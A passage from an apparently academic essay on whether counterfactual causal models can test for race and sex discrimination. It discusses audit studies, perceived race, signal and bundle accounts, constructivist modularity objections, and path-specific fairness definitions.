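Marcellesi rejects the fifth premise because it would rule out some obvious causes. Holland said that a pupil's achievement at primary school could not be a treatment, so it could not cause her choice of secondary school. But good marks get children into selective schools. Marcellesi concludes that some causes lie outside Holland's framework, and adds that researchers can use methods of causal inference that do not define effects by counterfactuals.

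This reply would not help a tester much. If race is a cause with no defined counterfactual, the word "because" in a discrimination claim may be justified, but nobody can check it by asking what would have happened otherwise. The school example is also weak, since a teacher can raise a pupil's achievement, and an experimenter could assign extra teaching at random. The example may show only that Holland drew the line in the wrong place.

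Marcellesi's case against the first premise matters more for testing. Holland calls race a necessary property because it could not be a treatment in an experiment. Marcellesi replies that the potential outcomes framework needs only a possible state of affairs in which the person has another race, whether or not an experimenter could bring it about.

He also thinks that one can describe such an experiment. Suppose a person's race r is a function of biological factors b and environmental factors e:

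r = f(b, e)

In a hypothetical experiment, an experimenter randomly assigns values of b and e to embryos thirty days after conception. She changes b by genetic engineering and e by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is presumably beyond present science, but it would violate no law of logic or nature. Marcellesi concedes that it would not change race if being black requires having black biological parents, since no engineering can alter ancestry.

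The embryo experiment meets Holland's standard for a causal claim, but it is a poor test of discrimination. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Naftali Weinberger (2023) points out that a woman rejected by a firm last week is not asking how her whole life would have gone as a person of another race. In that life she might never have applied for the job. The experiment would measure the total effect of race from before birth, and one employer is responsible for only a small part of that effect.

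### Setting a value or describing a change

Part of the disagreement comes from two views of what an intervention is. One requires only setting a variable to a value and calculating what follows. The other also requires a coherent description of how the thing the variable represents could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interventions of the second kind "possibility constrained". They need not be physically possible, so a change in the moon's pull on the tides still qualifies.

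The encyclopedia's example of a variable that fails the stricter requirement is "animal", with the values raven, kitten and lizard. Let X be 1 for a kitten and 0 for a lizard, and let Y be 1 for a warm-blooded animal and 0 for a cold-blooded one. The equation Y = X is correct for every kitten and lizard. If setting X in the equation is enough for causation, then being a kitten causes an animal to be warm-blooded. But nobody has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten, so on the stricter view the equation does not describe a causal relation. Supporters of that view would look for causes that can change, such as the genes that control an animal's colour or body temperature.

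Physics gives the stricter view some support. A conservation law links measurements on two entangled particles, however far apart they are, so anyone who knows one result can calculate the other. Yet most physicists deny that one result causes the other, because nobody can manipulate one particle by acting on the other.

The two ideas lead to different answers about race. If setting is enough, race is a cause whenever changing the value of A in a correct set of equations changes Y. Álvarez and Ruggieri's law-school model meets this requirement, since replacing R = 1 with R = 0 adds 4.64 points to a test score. The calculation works whether or not "this man, but white" describes anything. On the stricter view, the answer depends on what the analyst means by changing race. Holland could find no coherent description of such a change and concluded that race is not a cause, while Marcellesi offered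 one, the embryo experiment, and concluded that race can be a cause.

Weinberger thinks the difficulty with varying race is usually that there are too many possible changes. An experimenter might change a person's appearance, how others classify her in one situation, or whether she lives in a society with racial disparities. Each is a different experiment with its own result, so "the effect of race" is undefined until somebody specifies the change. Weinberger cares whether the attribute can vary while the person's other properties, or at least their distribution in a group, stay the same, and doubts that it matters whether she would still be the same person afterwards.

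Sex meets that criterion more easily than race in one respect. Sex is close to random at conception, so comparing boys with girls makes sense even if no particular girl could have been a boy. This supports claims about populations, but it leaves unclear what it would mean to change one applicant's sex on the day a firm read her application.

The stricter idea suits a discrimination test better, because a tester must be able to say what she is changing in order to say what she has found. She can accept it without accepting Holland's conclusion. Scholars from several fields have made three proposals about what experiments on race vary, and each can be applied to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, where the callback rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for white names than for black ones.

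### The employer's perception

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The decision-maker then receives the treatment. Even if an applicant's race is fixed, a researcher can vary what an employer believes it to be.

The proposal also specifies when the treatment occurs. A natural choice, according to Greiner's *Timing Is Everything*, is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything settled before then, such as the applicant's degree, can't be an effect of the treatment, so a researcher may hold it fixed. Anything that comes later, such as the interviewer's notes, may be an effect, and holding it fixed could hide discrimination. Greiner and Rubin illustrate this with studies of race in death penalty decisions.

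The résumé experiment fits this account well. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed what employers were likely to believe about an applicant's race, and the 3.2 points are the average effect of that change. The account also explains why they dropped Maurice and Jerome, names that many people did not recognise as black.

Marcellesi has three objections to replacing race with perceived race. He asks why we should not also replace experience with perceived experience, and whose perception counts when many employers together produce a wage gap. His third objection concerns what makes an employer perceive someone as black. If race causes nothing, the perception must come from something merely correlated with race, such as skin colour. But skin colour and race do not match perfectly, so an employer who acts on skin colour will harm some people outside the racial group and spare some within it. Marcellesi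 thinks this is discrimination by skin colour rather than by race.

The third complaint is less damaging than it looks. An employer who rejects a woman because he believes she is black is acting on a belief about race, whatever gave him the belief. The question of whose perception counts is harder to answer. Weinberger adds that perception can't replace race in a model that includes earlier discrimination. If poor schools left a black applicant with fewer qualifications, an employer's perception of her race today can't have caused that.

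Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection is that researchers rarely say what people perceive when they perceive race. They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. Ursula shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, and records whether they scream. Some see her with a pointed hat and warts, others with a flat hat and clear skin. The society's official test for a witch is whether she weighs less than a duck. If the pointed hat and warts made people think only of that low weight, the two audiences would see the same gestures made by women of different weights. But if they bring to mind everything people believe about witches, one audience sees a witch casting a spell and the other sees a woman talking to herself.

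Employers' perceptions raise the same question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal records. A researcher who excludes such beliefs from the effect of a name may think they are not part of perceiving someone as black, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. Or she may think they are part of it but that an employer is entitled to act on them. That is a moral judgement, which she should state and defend.

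The finding that employers treated the names differently holds despite this objection. But the objection means that "the effect of perceived race" refers to a set of beliefs, and two researchers can disagree about which beliefs belong in that set while agreeing on the callback data.

### One component at a time

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which can change even if the whole can't. The elements they list include skin colour, dialect, religion, neighbourhood, diet, wealth and region of ancestry. A researcher picks one element and varies it. On this account, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied one element, the name, and left the others unchanged.

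Weinberger objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor doesn't explain why the experimenters chose those names. Replacing Emily with Lakisha tests for race discrimination because employers take Lakisha to be black, whereas replacing Emily with Anne changes the name without testing for race discrimination. The name matters as a stand-in for race, not as a part of it. The metaphor also leaves unclear which sticks belong in the bundle and how the effect of one is related to the effect of race.

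The approach is more useful when the component itself is of interest. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply a version of it to exam questions. In the 1980s, a mathematics question about basketball produced the largest gap between the sexes on the SAT, the American college admission test, with about 27 percent more boys than girls answering correctly. Suk and Lyu find it unclear what "if she had been a boy" would mean here, and instead ask how a girl would have answered if she had had as much exposure to sports as boys typically do. An exam board can act on the answer, for example by choosing another setting for the problem.

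Their model assigns every girl the girls' level of exposure and every boy the boys' level, which is plainly a simplification, since some girls play basketball every day. A test-maker can be satisfied with learning that exposure to sports explains the gap, but a complainant still has to connect the component with her sex.

### A signal of race

Weinberger's own proposal is that these experiments vary a signal. Let C be the category, such as race, S a signal that reliably tracks it, such as a name, and Y the decision:

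C → S → Y

The researcher changes S from the value it would have if the applicant were black to the value it would have if the applicant were white, and holds C fixed. If the callback changes, the researcher has found an effect of race that reaches the employer through the name.

A name can still carry information about race to an employer when the researcher assigns it by tossing a coin. Her intervention cuts the arrow from C to S, so the name no longer depends on anybody's race, but it cuts the arrow only inside the experiment. The employer draws his conclusions from the world outside it, where names still depend on race.

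1. Outside the experiment, names go with race because black and white parents tend to choose different ones. Employers have learned this from the people they have met.
2. The researcher assigns names at random to résumés that she has adapted from those of real people. Suppose 20 percent of those people are black. Then 20 percent of the résumés headed "Lakisha" come from a black person, the same as for those headed "Emily".
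3. The employer doesn't know about the coin. Suppose 95 percent of the Lakishas in his city are black. He reads the résumé as an ordinary application and is 95 percent sure that the applicant is black.
4. The researcher has chosen names that differ as they would if the applicant's race differed, so the employer receives the information that a real difference in race would have given him.

P(black | Lakisha) among résumés in the experiment = 0.20

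P(black | Lakisha) among people in the city = 0.95

The employer acts on the second figure. If he learned of the coin toss, he would use the first instead, the names would no longer work as signals, and the experiment would fail. Similarly, a passer-by who sees a low barometer reading may go home for an umbrella, not knowing that someone has pushed the needle down.

Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a perfect copy, purely because of how societies value art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but an auction house could list an original as a forgery. The painting's authenticity is still distinct from its catalogue listing. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be a social status and still be distinct from the names and faces by which people recognise it.

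His account also covers studies in which researchers don't change the signal of race themselves. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that police can't see a driver's race in the dark, so a larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers were using race to decide whom to stop. Darkness blocks the signal of race, as the orchestras' screen blocked the signal of sex.

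The signal account gives a debatable result when an employer rejects a white man whom he wrongly believes to be black. Weinberger accepts that this man may not count as a victim of race discrimination on his view, which ties discrimination to signals that track race correctly. The perception account can count him as a victim, since the employer perceived him as black.

The main objection is that the list of signals to change may have no end. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man speaking Hillary Clinton's words and copying her gestures, and a woman doing the same for Donald Trump. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This may not be good evidence that being a woman didn't hurt her, because people judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman. Perhaps the actor should have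 smiled less, and then perhaps his voice and posture needed adjusting too. Weinberger agrees that when so much has to change, the question of how voters would have treated a male Clinton no longer has a clear causal meaning. He thinks cases lie on a spectrum. A written application, on which the name is the only sign of race, is near the manageable end, and a face-to-face interview is further along.

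### Lending by district

The bank that lends cautiously in the flood valley doesn't know applicants' race or ethnic origin. It still approves 38 percent of one ethnic group's applications and 62 percent of everyone else's, because most of the group live in the valley.

On the perception account, a tester has nothing to vary in the bank's decisions, because no loan officer forms a belief about origin. If a manager had marked off the valley because he thought of it as the group's district, a tester could treat that perception as the cause. If he looked only at flood maps, then on this account, origin had no effect, even though the group gets fewer loans.

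On the component account, the tester can change an applicant's address from the valley to the hills, which raises the chance of a loan from 30 to 70 percent. But the change would help a valley resident of any origin just as much. It measures an effect of origin only if address is a component of origin, and the account has no rule for deciding whether it is.

Weinberger sets this kind of lending aside as more complicated than the cases his proposal covers. His diagram still applies in a way, with the address in place of S. The bank doesn't use the address to work out anyone's origin, so the address is an ordinary mediator, not a signal. The 24-point gap is an effect of origin only if origin determined where the group lives, for example because landlords in the hills turned them away. If the group's ancestors settled in the valley for their own reasons, changing one applicant's origin would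 not change her address, so the effect would be zero.

All three proposals therefore work best for direct discrimination, in which someone recognises a person's group and reacts to it. When a neutral rule causes the harm, the tester needs to know how the group came to be in a position where the rule harms it.

### Suspending judgement

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, draws a more cautious conclusion than Holland. He argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on a causal hypothesis that has many unmeasured confounders, and that every hypothesis about the effects of race has them. On his view, race may be a cause, but the usual methods can't establish that it is.

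Tolbert uses "confounder" broadly, to cover two problems. One is a lack of overlap between groups. The standard methods require that, for every race r and every combination x of the traits that the analyst adjusts for,

P(R = r | X = x) > 0

Suppose a town has 500 white families with incomes above $200,000 and no black families with incomes that high. Its lending records can't show how banks treat rich black applicants, because there are none. A larger sample helps if few members of a group hold a position, but not if society has shut the whole group out of it, as happened under American slavery and the Indian caste system. Tolbert concludes that the most severe discrimination is also the hardest to measure. He suggests that this adds to the case for reparations, since a more equal society would make the effects of race easier to study.

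The other problem is ambiguity. Doctors once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, but one type of cholesterol raises the risk and the other lowers it, so the effect of changing the total depends on the mix. "Black" may likewise cover a recent Nigerian immigrant with a university degree and an American whose ancestors were enslaved. Tolbert thinks finer categories would predict income better, but they would give us the effects of ancestry or immigration history rather than of race.

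Tolbert reports Daniel Malinsky's objection that wealth and neighbourhood are consequences of race, so an analyst who wants the total effect of race should not adjust for them. If she adjusts only for variables like age, every combination of their values will include people of each race. Tolbert answers that a group's poverty also helps to create and maintain its racial status, so wealth is a cause of race as well. This reply applies a claim about groups to individuals. A group's poverty may shape how others see its race, but an applicant's own wealth does not determine her race.

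The lack of overlap is a more serious problem when an analyst uses records to estimate a direct effect, because that requires comparing people of different races with the same income. The résumé experiment avoids the problem because the researchers created overlap by putting black and white names on résumés of every quality. Tolbert's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt estimates of race's general effect on income, but a weak reason to doubt that employers reacted to a name.

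Weinberger gives a practical reason for keeping causal claims about race. An American employer can usually legally reject an applicant out of personal dislike, but not because of her race. If nobody could distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about her, courts could not distinguish these two reasons either.

### Leaving the attribute alone

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* avoids the problem another way, by keeping each person's race or sex as it is and using *backtracking* counterfactuals. Pearl's procedure replaces the value of the attribute and keeps the person's unrecorded factors, whereas backtracking keeps all the model's equations and lets some of the unrecorded factors differ. The analyst asks how the applicant's circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way.

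Suppose a firm hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualification score is above 0. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test compares the scores that would get an applicant from each group hired. Any score is enough for a majority applicant, and these scores average 0. A minority applicant needs a score above 0, and these scores average about 0.8. A rejected minority applicant with a score of −1 would have to raise it by a whole standard deviation to be hired. The analyst can find the double standard by varying only the scores, without imagining that anyone belonged to another group.

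The analyst must still decide which traits count as things that people could change. If she counts the admission test score as one in the law-school data, four ways of predicting students' grades all fail the test, including random guessing. Random guessing fails because the groups' admission scores differ before anybody makes a prediction. The test can therefore reveal unequal opportunities, but it does not isolate the decision-maker's part in them. A firm that hired by lottery would fail it whenever the groups' qualifications differed, even though it had treated nobody worse because of race.

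## Whether everything else can stay equal

Most of the tests so far separate a person's race or sex from everything else about her, then change the race or sex while holding the rest fixed or adjusting it. To do this, a tester has to know which traits belong to race and which merely go along with it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that traits cannot be divided this way, so nobody can measure the effect of race with everything else equal.

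### A comedian in white make-up

Her title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch. Eddie Murphy, a black comedian, puts on white make-up, prepares by watching the soap opera *Dynasty* and reading greeting cards, and goes out into New York as Mr. White. A shop gives him a free newspaper. When the last black man gets off a city bus, the remaining passengers start a party. A white banker lends him $50,000 without collateral, credit history or identification, and tells him he doesn't really have to pay it back.

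Kohler-Hausmann jokes that Murphy pioneered the audit study with his sketch. Her objection differs from Holland's, which was that nobody can change a person's race. She accepts that make-up or a name on a résumé gets round this practical obstacle, but argues that the make-up changed only the signs by which people recognise race.

She holds a *constructivist* view, on which slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories Americans now use. On this view, being black in the United States partly means having a certain social position and being subject to what other people take blackness to mean. Murphy in make-up has still lived the life of a black man. A man who had been white since birth would probably have had different schools, neighbours and encounters with the police. If we give that white man all of Murphy's experiences, we give him much of what being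 black consists in, so he is not Murphy with only the race changed. Marcellesi's imaginary experiment on embryos would overcome Holland's difficulty but not this one, because it would produce two different lives and the experimenter still couldn't tell which differences were part of race.

Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects some outcome. A researcher who removed the country's history, institutions, language and culture to isolate "being Germany" would have nothing left to study.

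Kohler-Hausmann thinks the problem remains if a researcher varies an employer's perception of race instead. Suppose the researcher tries to make a black and a white applicant look equally educated by listing a high-school diploma for both. Segregation and neglect have left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may think less of the black applicant's diploma. The researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, but that makes the black applicant unusual. She could name a racially integrated school, but some cities have hardly any. She could add a test score, but scores also reflect unequal schooling. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential.

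### The modularity argument

Mossé and colleagues set out the general form of the objection, which Kohler-Hausmann developed with Lily Hu, in four steps.

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is *modular*, meaning that one can change it while the other mechanisms in the model stay as they are.
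3. Race is socially constructed, partly out of the other traits in the model, so it is not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

The second step concerns modularity, which every calculation in this field assumes. Modularity requires that changing one variable be a separate act from changing another. The other variables may still take new values as a result. When Álvarez and Ruggieri worked out a law-school applicant's white counterpart, they changed R from 1 to 0 and kept the equations for grades and test scores, and the counterpart's test score rose. Colour and shade fail the requirement, because nobody can change a crimson ball from red to blue and leave it crimson. A diagram with an arrow from "red" to "crimson" therefore does not describe a causal relation.

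The argument's supporters think race and a résumé are related in the same way. Suppose a tester changes the name on a résumé from Jamal to Greg but keeps the university, Howard, which is historically black. An employer who found Howard an ordinary choice for Jamal may wonder why Greg went there, so the unchanged line now has a different meaning. If the tester replaces Howard with a university that Greg would be more likely to attend, she has changed something she meant to hold equal.

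This example alone doesn't prove the third step. Causal models can let the effect of a name depend on the university listed next to it. The equation for the callback then contains a term for the combination, as Knobe's equation for Samantha's illiteracy did for genes and racism. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu need the stronger claim that having gone to Howard is part of what being black *is*. So-called thin constructivists deny this, saying that race rests on appearance and ancestry alone, although social practices determine what follows from them. On their view, race affects which university someone attends, so the university is a mediator and the usual methods apply.

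The stronger view, thick constructivism, has its own problem. If universities and neighbourhoods are part of race, it seems people could change race by changing address. Mossé and colleagues answer that a trait can be part of race without being enough to change it. This reply is reasonable, but it means researchers can't test whether a trait is part of race by changing the trait and seeing whether the person's race changes.

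### Sex and mathematics

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the parallel argument about sex, using Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley admissions. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the diagram stands for two equations:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex in mathematics admissions, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to mathematics and compares applications marked "male" with applications marked "female". This replaces the first equation and leaves the second unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the two equations aren't independent. In their view, mathematics is "a male-y thing", and part of what it means to be a woman in a university is that people don't expect to find her in the mathematics department. If women had always applied there as often as men, an admissions committee would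 see a female applicant differently, so g would have changed too.

They explain the point with religion. A diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the Pope's infallibility and to attending Mass on Sunday. Modularity would allow an analyst to send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturday instead and assume that being Catholic still had all its other effects. But these beliefs and practices help make up the religion, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water, rather than being caused by it. Removing a hydrogen ion from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

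Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast sex with having attached earlobes. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the trait would still be only a physical feature. But if teachers and parents steered everyone with attached earlobes towards the humanities, being treated as unsuited to mathematics would become part of belonging to the group.

The argument is much stronger against a change to a whole society than against a change to one application. If half of all mathematics applicants were women, sex might well mean something different to the committee. But relabeling one woman's application as a man's does not change the proportion of men in the department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it easy to imagine telling a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then observing the decision. They deny only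 that this would separate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of the belief. The size of the change also matters for names. Mossé and colleagues mention a researcher who sends out so many résumés from Jamals in a city that recruiters change their idea of who has that name. An ordinary correspondence study is too small to do this.

### Letting the other traits move

Álvarez and Ruggieri respond to the critique by keeping the counterfactual and adjusting the comparator. For example, their law-school model matched a non-white man who scored 43 on the test with a white man who scored 47.64.

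This deals with the complaint that the same score can represent different achievements, but not with the third step, because their model still treats race as a variable separate from the test score, with an arrow between them. A thick constructivist would say that the missing 4.64 points are partly what being non-white consists in, not an effect of it. The numerical result may be the same on either reading. Kohler-Hausmann's further worry, that a category might have different effects if its usual disadvantages disappeared, matters less here, because the method involves a hypothetical change to one applicant at a time and leaves society unchanged.

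Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, goes further and argues that a causal effect of race need not hold everything else equal. In his view, researchers have treated this as a condition of sound inference, but it is a choice about what to measure. One of his examples is a French study that sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin, some apparently Muslim and others apparently Christian. The Muslim applicants received fewer positive responses. But French arguments about discrimination mostly concern Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group.

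Leavitt's main illustration is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The file gives the suspect's race and the place of arrest, which is either Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, or the Upper East Side, which is rich and largely white. Suppose that researchers assign such files to prosecutors at random and find these charging rates:

| Place of arrest | Black suspect | White suspect |
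|---|---|---|
| Brownsville | 65% | 60% |
| Upper East Side | 35% | 30% |

With the place held equal, being black adds 5 points. Now suppose that 80 percent of black suspects and 30 percent of white suspects are arrested in Brownsville. Weighting each column by where that group's arrests happen gives

black suspects: 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 59 percent

white suspects: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 percent

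and a difference of 20 points. Leavitt calls this second kind of figure a *within-race* effect. The same experiment yields both figures without confounding, because chance decided which prosecutor read which file. It doesn't matter for this purpose that race and neighbourhood go together. He also has an answer to the third step of the modularity argument. People classify one another by race according to actual or presumed descent, so a white suspect in Brownsville is unexpected but still white, and every combination in the table makes sense.

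Holding other traits equal can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when the comparison let associated traits vary with ethnicity, but not when it held those traits equal.

The within-race effect is hard to interpret if the prosecutors ignore race and charge 60 percent of everyone from Brownsville and 30 percent of everyone from the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero, but the within-race effect is still 54 − 39 = 15 points. Leavitt counts that difference as an effect of race. The prosecutors could answer that they responded only to neighbourhood, much as the bank in the flood valley responded only to the address. The 15 points are an effect of race if neighbourhood is part of race; otherwise they measure a neutral rule that falls harder on one group. The experiment can't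 show which description is right. Leavitt also allows mixed comparisons. In a study of police violence, a researcher might hold fixed whether a person openly carried a weapon, because the law treats that as relevant to the use of force, and let dress and neighbourhood vary by race.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for algorithms that leaves race alone and imagines society without certain unjust processes. The paper defends the test on the ground that the critique concerns attempts to vary race. But it also raises the possibility of extending the critique, since one might say that nobody can remove housing segregation from American history and leave the rest of society as it is. That extension is a serious problem for the test because removing segregation changes a whole society, and the modularity argument works best against changes of that kind.

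### Red and crimson

Mossé and colleagues accept thick constructivism but reject the conclusion that causal models can't represent discrimination. They think both sides wrongly assume that race and the traits that make it up must appear in the same model.

Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red. We can say that it pecks at a ball because the ball is crimson, or because the ball is red. Both are true, and each has its own causal model. One contains the shades (crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise) and the other contains only red and blue. An *alignment* is a rule that translates the detailed model into the simpler one:

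crimson, scarlet → red

cyan, turquoise → blue

Any two models can be aligned in some way, so a good alignment must also be *causally consistent*: changing the shade in the detailed model and then translating the result into the simple one must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. If the bird pecks at 90 percent of crimson and scarlet balls and 10 percent of cyan and turquoise ones, every change from red to blue lowers the rate by 80 points, and the simple model is a correct *abstraction* of the detailed one. If the bird instead pecks at only 10 percent of scarlet balls, and the other rates stay the same, the drop is 80 points for crimson balls and zero for scarlet ones, so red has no single effect.

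Mossé and colleagues put race in the simpler model and traits such as appearance, ancestry, name and education in the detailed one. Each model only has to be modular within itself. Changing a person's race requires changing some of the detailed traits, but this is no more a defect than having to choose a shade when turning a ball blue. When a researcher changes the name Greg to Jamal, the change in the detailed model corresponds to a change of race in the simpler one.

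The framework also avoids an awkward implication of some experiments. Suppose a man and a woman in an audit study both attend interviews in skirts. With a single model, holding the skirt fixed would imply that clothing is not part of gender, though the researcher may have designed the study because she thinks it is. With two models, she can count clothing as part of gender and still compare a woman in a skirt with a man in a skirt.

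Whether race behaves like red is partly an empirical question. Kline and colleagues detected no difference in how employers responded to different first names within a race and sex, so one distinctively black name seems to work much like another. But names are only one constituent of race. Replacing Harvard with Howard on a résumé may also change the race an employer has in mind, and could affect callbacks quite differently from replacing Greg with Jamal. Mossé and colleagues relax the requirement so that the separate effects need only be close to their average, but they leave open whether race meets even this standard across different settings.

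Counterfactual tests for discrimination leave several decisions to moral judgement. Someone must decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, how to combine unequal effects into one figure, and which comparisons matter. For example, a résumé that describes many real people named Greg may describe very few named Jamal. An auditor might still change the name because she thinks black students from mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates. If she finds no gap, she can conclude that there is no discrimination only if no other comparison matters. A comparison between graduates of the schools that black and white students typically attend might also matter.

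These are largely the questions that Kohler-Hausmann says a researcher has to answer before detecting discrimination. Mossé and colleagues show that a causal model can include the answers, which is enough to block the fourth step, but a researcher can't get the answers from the model.

### "If I had been Black"

Ordinary speakers have no trouble with counterfactuals about race, though these worry statisticians. The philosopher Bernstein calls such sentences *countersocials* in *Social Dependence*. She accepts that many of them suppose something impossible, but denies that this makes them automatically true. She compares two sentences about a black driver. It seems true that the police would have let her drive on if she had not been black, but false that the tulips beside a certain road would then have flowered sooner. Under the logical convention in Marcellesi's reconstruction of Holland,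 every sentence that supposes something impossible is automatically true, so both of these would be true.

Bernstein adds that a category may be essential to one person and not to another. One woman might have remained herself as a man, while another would not. The sentence "if I had been a man, that meeting would have been easier" would then describe something possible for the first woman and impossible for the second. Bernstein wants one account that covers both cases, so she evaluates such sentences by comparing the actual world with *impossible worlds*, which are descriptions of ways things could not have been. She concludes that social categories are literally causes, since changing them changes what happens.

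Someone who prefers the older convention could reply that the sentence about the driver seems true only because we hear it as a claim about how the police treat black people. That would do little to weaken a discrimination claim, because a tester can study how the police treat people without supposing that anyone changed race.

Bernstein's account is less helpful about what else to change. When Barack Obama ran for president in 2008, people often called him articulate. She says that to ask whether they would have done so if he had not been black, we must vary his name, his way of presenting himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago, as well as his skin color. She agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that race involves far more than its visible signs, but she still finds the question meaningful. She does not offer a full theory of which impossible world is closest, so two people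 could agree that the question about Obama makes sense and still answer it differently because they changed different things.

### One employer and one name

The modularity argument doesn't affect the callback gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. The name and the university are separate lines on a résumé, and a researcher can print any combination of them. Sending one more résumé doesn't change what race means in Boston or Chicago. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she denies that they isolate the effect of race alone. She thinks people accept the evidence because they already believe that applicants with those credentials should get the same response.

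The gap also includes any effect the name had on how the employer read the rest of the résumé, such as a lower opinion of Lakisha's diploma. A tester who asks only whether the employer treated Lakisha worse because he took her to be black can leave these effects in. The objection is a problem mainly for a tester who wants to measure the effect of race without them, because that tester has to specify which ones to remove.

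Matching résumés also limits what an employer can prove by passing the test. Suppose he responds equally to Greg and Jamal when their résumés match, but strongly prefers applicants with unpaid internships, which fewer black applicants can afford. Swapping the names would show no difference in treatment. Hu argued in Phenomenal World that being less able to turn one's qualities into an impressive résumé may be part of what being black means in the American labour market. If so, matched résumés leave out part of the attribute being tested. A thin constructivist would call the internship preference neutral and look for indirect discrimination instead. Either way, the employer can't use the matched-pair result to defend the preference.

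In some decisions, there is nothing like a name that researchers can swap. Kohler-Hausmann's example is a police department deciding how many officers to send to each neighbourhood. The commanders always know which neighbourhoods are black and which are white. Because they don't learn this at a particular moment, researchers have no earlier facts they can safely hold fixed. In a segregated city, researchers may also find no white neighbourhood similar enough to compare with a black one.

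## Causing worse treatment and discriminating

In the last of the five steps, the tester infers discrimination from the finding that a decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. This inference can fail even if she has overcome all the difficulties above, because an attribute can make a difference without anyone discriminating. Some people also seem to suffer discrimination although their own race or sex made no difference.

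### A Spanish test

Castro, in *Just Machines*, imagines a company offering an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Applicants take a test that only fluent speakers pass, and all of them had the chance to study the language. One applicant, Simon, isn't Hispanic and never studied Spanish, so he fails. Castro's causal model assumes that a Hispanic applicant would pass without lessons, though in reality being Hispanic would only make passing more likely. In the model, Simon would have passed if he had been Hispanic, so the procedure is not counterfactually fair. Castro still thinks it is fair, and few people would say that the company discriminated against Simon.

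Another company might have no use for Spanish but set the same test to keep out people who aren't Hispanic. Simon would fail there too, and he would have passed if he had been Hispanic. Because the counterfactual is the same for both companies, telling them apart requires asking whether the job needs the skill and why the employer chose the test.

Castro argues that measures like counterfactual fairness check whether someone applies a rule equally but not whether the rule should be applied at all. If police arrest black people more often for offences that all races commit at the same rate, software could apply the rule "detain whoever is likely to be rearrested" equally to everyone, and the rule would still be unfair.

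The attribute matters as well. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be acting wrongly, for instance because she owes applicants a judgement of their academic merit. But they think the rejection lacks the special wrong of rejecting someone for her sex, because nobody else holds attached earlobes against people.

### Counting only some routes

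One response to Simon's case is to keep the counterfactual but limit it to unfair causal routes. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along those routes only. If the route from ethnicity through knowledge of Spanish to the test result is fair, Simon's failure is no longer evidence against the company.

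*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) states the general definition. Let Π be the set of routes from the attribute A to the decision D that someone has classed as unfair. The path-specific counterfactual

D_{Π, a, a′}

is the decision that results when A takes the new value a′ along the routes in Π and keeps its actual value a along all the others. If Π contains every route, this gives back counterfactual fairness. If it contains only the arrow that runs straight from A to D, it gives the direct effect.

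Suppose a firm promotes anyone who scores at least 80 points. With A = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U₁ and U₂ for everything unrecorded, the equations are

training days = 10 − 4A + U₁

projects = 20 − 2A + 0.5 × training days + U₂

score = 3 × training days + 2 × projects − 5A

Managers give women four fewer days of training. Training helps everyone finish more projects. Women also finish two fewer projects for another reason, which is that more of them work shorter hours. Finally, the promotion committee takes five points off every woman's score. An analyst might class the routes like this:

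| Route from sex to score | Points a woman loses | Analyst's view |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 5 | Unfair |
| Through training | 4 × 3 = 12 | Unfair |
| Through training, then projects | 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 | Unfair |
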